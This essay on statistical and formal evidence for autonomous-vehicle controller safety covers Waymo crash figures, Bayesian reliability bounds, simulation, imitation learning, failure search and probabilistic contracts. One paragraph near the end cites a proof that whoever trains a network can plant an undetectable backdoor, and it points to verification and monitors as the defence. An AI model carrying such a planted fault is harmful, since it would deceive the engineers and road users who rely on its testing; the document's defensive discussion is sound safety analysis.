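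A real fleet will probably have some deaths, and estimating its death rate takes more driving than showing that the rate is below a given limit. If the rate were near the human one, a company would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in police reports, so about 4 million injury-free miles would support a claim to match that rate. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock cited neither of the 1993 papers, which had made the same kind of calculation for aircraft.

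Waymo's fleet has now driven almost that far. The company counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out at roughly 183 crashes instead of 1,024. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reported reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

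Luck cannot explain the difference between 3 and 58, since even the upper 95% limit on Waymo's rate of such crashes is only about a seventh of the human rate. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo counts fatal crashes and serious injuries in one category, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the three crashes were fatal. If none was, the upper limit is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national death rate. One fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.75, and three to 2.9.

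Waymo made these comparisons itself. It counts its crashes regardless of fault, adjusts the human figures for the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures to allow for crashes not reported to the police. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million of the earlier miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin.

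Waymo's human benchmarks also exclude freeways, so the comparison says little about how the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

### Whose miles are they?

The 3/n bound applies to one unchanging controller, but Waymo's software changed while the miles accumulated, for example with a June 2026 update for construction zones. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total as 127 million miles in September 2025, and Waymo (2026) gives it as more than 220 million by the end of March 2026. The fleet drove over half of those miles in the last nine months, and about 51 million in the last three.

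Suppose engineers counted only the miles since a major update three months earlier. Even with no deaths in those 51 million miles, they could claim only that the death rate is below 5.9 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate. If a company updates its software every month, no version is driven far enough to show that its death rate is as low as the human rate.

Counting the miles from all versions together has the opposite weakness, because a good average can hide a bad version. Suppose the newest software had driven 10 million miles and was no safer than a human driver. It would have caused about two serious crashes, but a total of three in 271 million miles would still look excellent.

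The miles driven on earlier versions are surely still worth something, because most updates change a small part of the software and engineers make them to improve it. But it is hard to say how much of that record can count as evidence for a new version.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements that the assessor can defend, and uses the least favourable result that any prior consistent with them would produce.

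Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, use a car as an example. Before road testing, its engineers are 90% sure that it causes at most 10⁻¹⁰ fatal events per mile. They want to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸, roughly the human rate. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The engineers have said nothing about the remaining 10%. The worst case is a rate only just above 10⁻⁸, because a much worse car would probably give itself away in testing.
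2. The odds in the car's favour are therefore 9 to 1 before the test, and they have to reach 19 to 1.
3. A car with a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ would complete 75.5 million miles without a fatal event with a probability of about 99%. A car just above 10⁻⁸ would do so with a probability of about 47%.
4. After such a test, the odds are 9 × 0.99/0.47, or about 19 to 1.

Without the initial belief, the engineers would need about 300 million miles. The belief reduces the driving needed by three quarters, so it needs solid evidence of its own, such as verification or the way the company developed the software.

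### Inheriting the old system's record

Regulators already accept informal arguments that a replacement is no worse than the original. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) quantifies how much confidence such an argument justifies.

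In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old. Both statements are true with a probability of at least 89%. In the other 11% of cases, nothing stops the new system from failing every time. Before any tests, the worst-case average failure probability is therefore

0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001 = 0.11

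A very good record for the old system and 90% confidence in the replacement guarantee almost nothing by themselves. The guarantee improves quickly with tests of the replacement.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case average failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |

After a thousand failure-free tests, the upper bound on the new system's failure rate is nearly as low as the old system's, but no number of tests can make it lower. The method assumes that the old system fails exactly 1 time in 1,000, which "at most 1 in 1,000" allows, and that the new system is exactly as bad, which "no worse" allows.

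The assessor can remove this floor by making a stronger statement about the old system. If the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that the old system never fails, the worst-case figure after 10,000 tests falls to 0.000037. Such a belief is plausible for a short program with a safety proof, which is the kind of controller that a network might replace. But a system that is no worse than one that never fails must never fail either. Together, the assessor's statements therefore imply at least a 40% chance that the network never fails, which is hard to defend unless somebody has verified the network.

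Littlewood and colleagues proved that giving the new system the same prior as the old one, then updating it with the new tests, is too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 0.001 and the new system passes 100,000 tests. Reusing the old prior gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the worst case for a system that is no worse is 26 in a million. The old prior includes some very unreliable systems, which the tests easily rule out. But the new system could be better than those and still "no worse" than the old one, while being bad in a way the tests are less likely to reveal.

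### When more good miles lower confidence

Salako and colleagues extended the method to a car that has driven safely in one city and is about to start driving in another. The same mathematics covers a new software version in the same city. At first, each safe mile under the old conditions reduces the number of safe miles needed under the new ones, sometimes to zero. Beyond a certain point, further safe miles under the old conditions increase that number without limit.

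This counterintuitive result follows from what the engineers have said. Suppose they are 95% sure that the car is at least as safe in the new city. In the worst case, the remaining 5% is the probability that the car is extraordinarily safe in the old city and slightly too dangerous in the new one. Billions of safe miles in the old city make it more believable that the car is extraordinarily safe there, and therefore also that it is too dangerous in the new city. To avoid this effect, engineers need evidence that a car that is very safe in one city cannot be dangerous in the other.

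Doubts about independence can have a similar result. An hour on an empty motorway may contain 36,000 correct decisions, but it is closer to one test than to 36,000. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that when an assessor allows for such links between tests, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence, because it also fits a controller that fails in clusters and hasn't yet met the conditions that cause them. Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite work in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* showing that even small departures from independence can matter a lot.

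### Records that leave out the kind of failure

A record can also be misleading if it has too little detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) covers a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Records may give only the total number of failures instead of the number of each type.

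A record that gives only the total number of failures supports the same claim as one that separates them by kind, until the first failure. Suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, and the assessor wants to regain 95% confidence. If the record gives only the total, about 10 billion further correct decisions seem to be enough. If it also shows which kind of failure occurred, the assessor needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

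This is because an acceptable monitor might fail almost entirely in one way. Suppose it sometimes misses a danger but raises a false alarm only once in 10¹⁵ decisions. A single false alarm in 900 billion decisions would then be very surprising, so it would count heavily against the monitor being acceptable. An assessor who knows only that "one failure" occurred can suppose it was a missed danger, which would be less surprising. If the assessor thinks an acceptable monitor might never fail in one of these ways, no amount of further success restores the confidence lost after a failure of that kind.

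An assessor who has only the total can get a conservative result by doing the calculation for every possible split between false alarms and missed dangers and using the lowest result. It is better to record the details from the start, so a manufacturer that plans to replace a controller later should log the type of each failure, the software version and the conditions.

These results hold only between significant software updates. Salako and Muhammad cite two studies by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues that use evidence from before an update to assess the software after it. The later study shows that operation before a change can strengthen a claim when there are few data from after it, if the assessor also has some confidence that the software is free of faults. Salako and Muhammad also describe Bishop and colleagues' proposal to release a vehicle in stages, so that safe operation of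 a small fleet justifies a slightly larger one. This works because claims about the near future need less evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 100 million safe miles give a 91% chance of another 10 million safe miles, but only a 9% chance of another billion.

### Can simulation supply the missing hours?

These miles can be driven in simulation instead of on real roads. Running 10,000 copies of a simulator, each 100 times faster than real time, would complete three billion hours in about four months, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle.

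The result, however, is a claim about the simulator. Let p_sim be the probability of a failure in a simulated hour and p_real the probability in a real one. If TV is the total variation distance between simulated and real hours, the same measure of difference that limits detectors of unfamiliar images, then

p_real ≤ p_sim + TV

To claim a real failure probability of 10⁻⁹ from simulation, engineers would have to know that the simulator matches reality to within 10⁻⁹. If it leaves out a dangerous situation that occurs once in 100 million hours, observers would have to watch real traffic for about 100 million hours to see that situation once. Checking the simulator is therefore as large a task as testing the controller in real traffic, unless engineers have other reasons to trust the simulator, such as well-tested physics.

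Engineers can reduce the number of simulated runs with importance sampling. They choose dangerous situations more often than the simulator normally would, then correct for this when they count the failures. If p(x) is the normal probability of a situation x and q(x) the probability used in the test, the estimate from N runs is

failure probability ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed runs

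The airship in the earlier example crashes only after ten gusts in a row from the worst tenth of the range. If each run consists of ten independent gusts, the probability of a crash is one in ten billion per run. If the simulator instead draws each gust from the worst tenth with a probability of 90%, about 35% of runs end in a crash. Multiplying that share by (0.1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, corrects for the oversampling and gives the true probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Estimating this probability to within 20% takes about 180 runs with this method, while ordinary sampling would need nearly a trillion.

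The engineers can use so few runs only because they already know what causes the crash. Suppose the airship also crashes whenever the first five gusts all come from the calmest tenth. This happens in one ordinary run in 100,000, so it is by far the greater danger, but the altered simulator produces it in fewer than one run in five billion. After 180 runs the engineers would almost certainly report a crash probability of 10⁻¹⁰, when the true figure is about 10⁻⁵. They can guard against this error by mixing in ordinary runs, but they would need about 300,000 of them to rule out a danger of that size.

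The correction also uses the simulator's probabilities. If a strong gust in real weather is followed by another half the time, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1 × 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 5,000. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ is then too low by a factor of about two million, and more runs of the same simulator would make the engineers more confident in it without correcting the error. Salako and Muhammad also note that methods of this kind typically need a validated simulator.

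Simulation is more dependable for finding failures than for showing that there are none. When the network crashes a simulated vehicle, engineers can try to reproduce the situation on a test track, and a single confirmed crash is useful even if the simulator gave it a low probability. They can also run the old controller and its replacement through the same situations. If the replacement fails where the old controller succeeded, they have reason to be less confident that the network is no worse, and so to credit it with less of the old controller's record.

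## Average results in tests and promises about every case

The subtype rules apply to every state that the old precondition covers, but test results only support claims about how often a controller fails on inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A controller that rarely fails on such inputs can still break the rules in some states.

Suppose a learned controller breaks its contract in one state in a million. The chance that it passes 10,000 random tests is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. On the road it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If the states it encounters are independent and drawn from the same mix as the tests, it breaks its contract at least once in about 3.5% of hours. Someone who knows the bad state and can choose the input can make it fail immediately.

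More tests of the same kind would lower the 3/n bound, but they would still not support a claim about every state. They may not even measure the right failure rate, because a new controller changes the conditions in which it operates.

### The controller helps to choose its own inputs

Suppose the old controller braked early, so that at 10 m/s the gap fell below 15 m in one round in 10,000. The network brakes later and reaches such gaps in one round in ten. If it issues a forbidden command in 1% of these states and never elsewhere, a test on the old car's records will give an error rate of one in a million, but the rate on the road will be one in a thousand. More records from the old car would only make the engineers more certain of the wrong figure. This kind of shift does the most harm when a network is least accurate in the dangerous states, as the collision-avoidance networks were at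 close range.

A network that imitates the old controller can also cause the shift by making a mistake. Let ε be its error rate on the old controller's trips and T the number of steps in a trip. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its expected number of errors on its own trips can grow with T²ε. The first error has a chance of about ε of happening at each of the T steps, and it can lead to errors on up to T steps.

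If the first mistake takes the network into states where it always errs, and ε is 1 in 100,000, a ten-minute drive of 1,200 steps contains about seven errors on average instead of 0.012. A drive twice as long contains about four times as many.

The result is much better if the system recovers quickly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the total extra cost is at most uTε if one error would add at most u to the total cost were the old controller to take over straight afterwards. Here ε must be the error rate on the network's own trips. The paper's method, DAgger, lowers that rate by repeatedly adding the states the network reaches to the training data, along with the old controller's commands for them. The guarantee still concerns an average over trips.

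For controllers whose commands are continuous, such as accelerations, the worst case is more severe. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a plant where disturbances die out on their own. Their proof uses two plants, each with its own expert, and recordings that do not reveal which plant the network will control. Sending no commands would be safe on both plants but would imitate neither expert. Any smooth, deterministic network that imitates the recorded commands well makes one of the plants unstable. In a simulation of such a plant, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the trained networks.

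This theorem limits what a network can learn from recordings alone. It assumes that the learner does not know the plant's equations, but engineers who have a verified controller also have a plant model. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary imitation works if the recordings cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends adding noise to the expert's commands during recording, and concludes that engineers then don't need DAgger's repeated queries to the expert.

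The same paper supports action chunking, in which the network commits to several commands at a time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual reason, that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. But a car that commits to four half-second commands cannot react for two seconds, so it would need a gap of 30 m instead of 15 m to coast at 10 m/s.

### Looking for failures on purpose

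Random testing mostly covers easy situations. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much faster a directed search finds failures. They tested five networks that drove a simulated car, which failed if the car hit a wall, and five that kept a simulated humanoid upright, which failed if it fell.

Their search used a second network to predict failures. The finished controllers failed too rarely to provide examples, so the researchers trained the predictor on failures recorded earlier in the controllers' training, when they were weaker. The search drew many starting conditions from the usual distribution and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. The table gives the expected number of runs before the first failure.

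| Task | Random testing, median (range) | Directed search, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

Training the humanoid took just under 300,000 runs, and a random test of that many runs would still have had about a 6% chance of finding no failure. Random testing was also poor at choosing between controllers. Of 50 versions of the humanoid network, 36 never failed in the random tests, so the researchers could not rank them. The directed search picked out a version that was over three times as reliable.

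The method depends on the earlier versions failing in similar ways to the finished one. A simpler search, which reran the situations where a network had failed during training, found no failures for one of the humanoids. That network had learned to handle those situations but still fell in others.

The reported gains from newer methods are smaller, though the tasks and comparisons differ. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that many methods search for low rewards, which helps little with a well-trained network. In one standard pole-balancing task, for example, every successful run earns the same reward. Their method tries the hardest tasks first, then spreads the remaining tests evenly because a network can pass a hard task and fail an easier one. It cut testing effort by more than half compared with random tests. *Coverage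 Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines many runs that take little effort, for instance in a simulator, with a few tests of the real target. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling in driving, object handling and four-legged walking.

Even a twofold improvement is valuable when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot controller that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so random testing needs roughly 2,800 runs to find each failure.

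A single confirmed failure disproves a claim about every state, however rare the failing state is, but it does not measure the failure rate. A humanoid that falls on the 33rd directed run may fall only once in 110,000 ordinary runs. A search that finds no failure does not prove the claim, and the worst case engineers find depends on how thoroughly they search. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), trying up to 56 random settings for a simulated attacker never produced a stronger attack than a systematic search through a grid of settings.

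Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a fault that no feasible amount of input–output testing will detect. Testing a purchased network therefore can't rule out sabotage. But a proof that all the network's commands lie in the envelope would exclude every fault that leads to a forbidden command, planted or accidental. A monitor that checks each command would block forbidden ones when they occurred.

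### The case for statistical evidence

A safety proof covers every state of a model. Road tests cover only some states of the real car, but a few measured stops will reveal brakes that are weaker than the model assumes, which more work on the proof can't do. Engineers can also test a neural network that processes camera images, even when it is far too large to verify. Zheng and colleagues note that engineers need tests to set some of a monitor's alarm thresholds, because a formal specification may not determine the right values.

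An average is also the right measure for some decisions. A city that wants fewer road injuries has good reason to prefer a fleet that causes 82% fewer of them, even if nobody can promise how each car will behave in every situation. People in traffic don't normally search for the input that makes a network perform worst. The statistical claim is useful as long as everyone knows exactly what it covers.

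### What conformal prediction promises

The conformal methods that can bound a camera's errors follow a general rule. If engineers rank n recorded errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit, then

P(next error ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − α

The promise holds for any network, however its errors vary, as long as the recorded errors and the new one are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

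The promise is an average over all situations. Suppose 5% of images show fog. A camera network whose error is always within the limit in clear weather, but only 80% of the time in fog, still stays within it 99% of the time overall. The promise is also an average over all the sets of recordings that the engineers might have collected. With 999 recordings and α = 1%, new errors exceed the limit 1% of the time on average, but for about one set in 20 they exceed it more than 1.57% of the time.

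Engineers can make the promise cover whole trips by recording only the largest error of each trip. With 999 trips, the limit holds throughout the next trip with at least 99% probability. A new controller undermines this promise because its trips are not exchangeable with the recorded ones.

### What "probably approximately correct" means

A probably-approximately-correct (PAC) bound keeps the two kinds of chance apart. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the random choice of tests, the bound holds, and it limits the controller's failure probability on new inputs from the same distribution to ε. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. If a controller passes n independent tests, the bound holds for

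n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

With δ = 5%, this is the 3/n bound. The formula assumes that the engineers chose the controller before the tests. If they train K networks and keep one that passes everything, a bad network has K chances to be lucky, and the requirement becomes

n ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε

Engineers need about 3,000 tests to claim that a single network's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, but 9,900 if they choose the network from 1,000 candidates.

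Engineers can also derive PAC bounds from tests that concentrate on dangerous situations. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this for a set of starting states and mixes in ordinary tests so that no single result counts too heavily. If one test in ten is ordinary, no failure counts more than ten times as much as it would in ordinary testing.

Such bounds can be badly wrong when test results depend on one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters, the overall share of failures and the probability that one failure is followed by another. Suppose a controller fails on 1 decision in 1,000. If its failures are independent, it has about 1 chance in 22,000 of passing 10,000 tests in a row. If each failure has a 99.9%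 chance of being followed by another, the failures come in long runs with even longer gaps between them, and the controller has a 99% chance of passing the same number of tests.

### Contracts that state a probability

Engineers can write such limits into the contract. Under a probabilistic contract, a component must meet its guarantee with probability at least p whenever its assumption holds, over runs drawn from a stated distribution. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) adapted refinement and composition to an early version of such contracts, so that engineers could still analyse a system one component at a time. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) also builds on the ordinary refinement rule.

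Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines such contracts. It treats the sources of evidence differently:

- A proof gives p = 1 for every distribution of runs.
- Tests give a value of p for one distribution, together with a confidence level c.
- Engineers can also assume a value, for instance from a sensor maker's specification.

If two components meet their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both do so in the same run with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For a camera with 0.99 and brakes with 0.999, that is at least 0.989. This bound holds even if the components' failures are correlated. The evidence for each component must be independent, however, and the confidence in the combined bound is then the product of the two confidence levels.

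The tool's main example is an emergency-braking system that uses the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera. If the radar and the laser are both accurate, so is the median, however wrong the camera's estimate is. The sensor makers promise accuracy in certain conditions, which hold in 35% of the simulated situations, so a proof covers these and the tests can be concentrated on the other 65%. After eight hours, Vin and colleagues could claim with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. Testing the whole system in the usual way gave 91.55%, which the combined method had passed within 15 minutes.

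These claims are about a simulator and runs of limited length, and a real car would need a far better figure than 94.59%. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, consider lower bounds on the probability of success impractical for safety-critical systems. They instead look for sequences of neural controllers that complete a task with probability one from every starting state in a given set.

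### When a probabilistic contract is enough

A controller that always meets the old contract also meets it with a probability of at least 0.999. The reverse is not true, so a network with only the probabilistic contract fails the postcondition rule. It can replace the old controller only if everything that relied on the old contract can work with the weaker guarantee.

That is possible if the system's requirement was a probability from the start, such as a permitted number of collisions per million trips, and the network's failure rate stays within it. It is also possible if a monitor checks every command, because a forbidden command then leads to an intervention instead of a crash. At two commands a second, a network that proposes a forbidden command once in 1,000 decisions would cause about seven interventions an hour. If safety must hold without exception, or an attacker can choose the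 inputs, the probabilistic contract is not enough by itself.

Without a monitor, engineers have to replace the old induction argument, which had no time limit. If the probability of a forbidden command is at most ε in each round of the new loop, the car stays safe for T rounds with a probability of at least 1 − Tε. With ε at one in a million and ten decisions a second, this bound is 96.4% for one hour and guarantees nothing after 28 hours.

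| Part of the old safety argument | After the replacement |
|---|---|
| Every permitted command keeps the car able to stop | Still valid |
| The controller issues only permitted commands | Now a probability, which needs new tests |
| The car is safe for a trip of any length | Now a bound for a stated number of rounds |
| Another component's proof relies on the controller's guarantee | Redo it with the probability of failure included |
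| Tests show that the camera's error stays within a limit | Repeat the tests with the new controller driving |

The last row is needed even though the camera is the same, because a test result holds only for the distribution of runs that produced it. Engineers may therefore have to measure the camera's limit again on the new network's trips, as with a monitor's error limits. Vin and colleagues count retesting only the changed components as an advantage of contracts, and Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that engineers need not verify the whole system again when an updated component keeps its contracts and interfaces. This works for proofs, which hold for every distribution of runs, but Zheng and colleagues themselves insist that probabilistic guarantees must keep their assumptions when engineers combine them.
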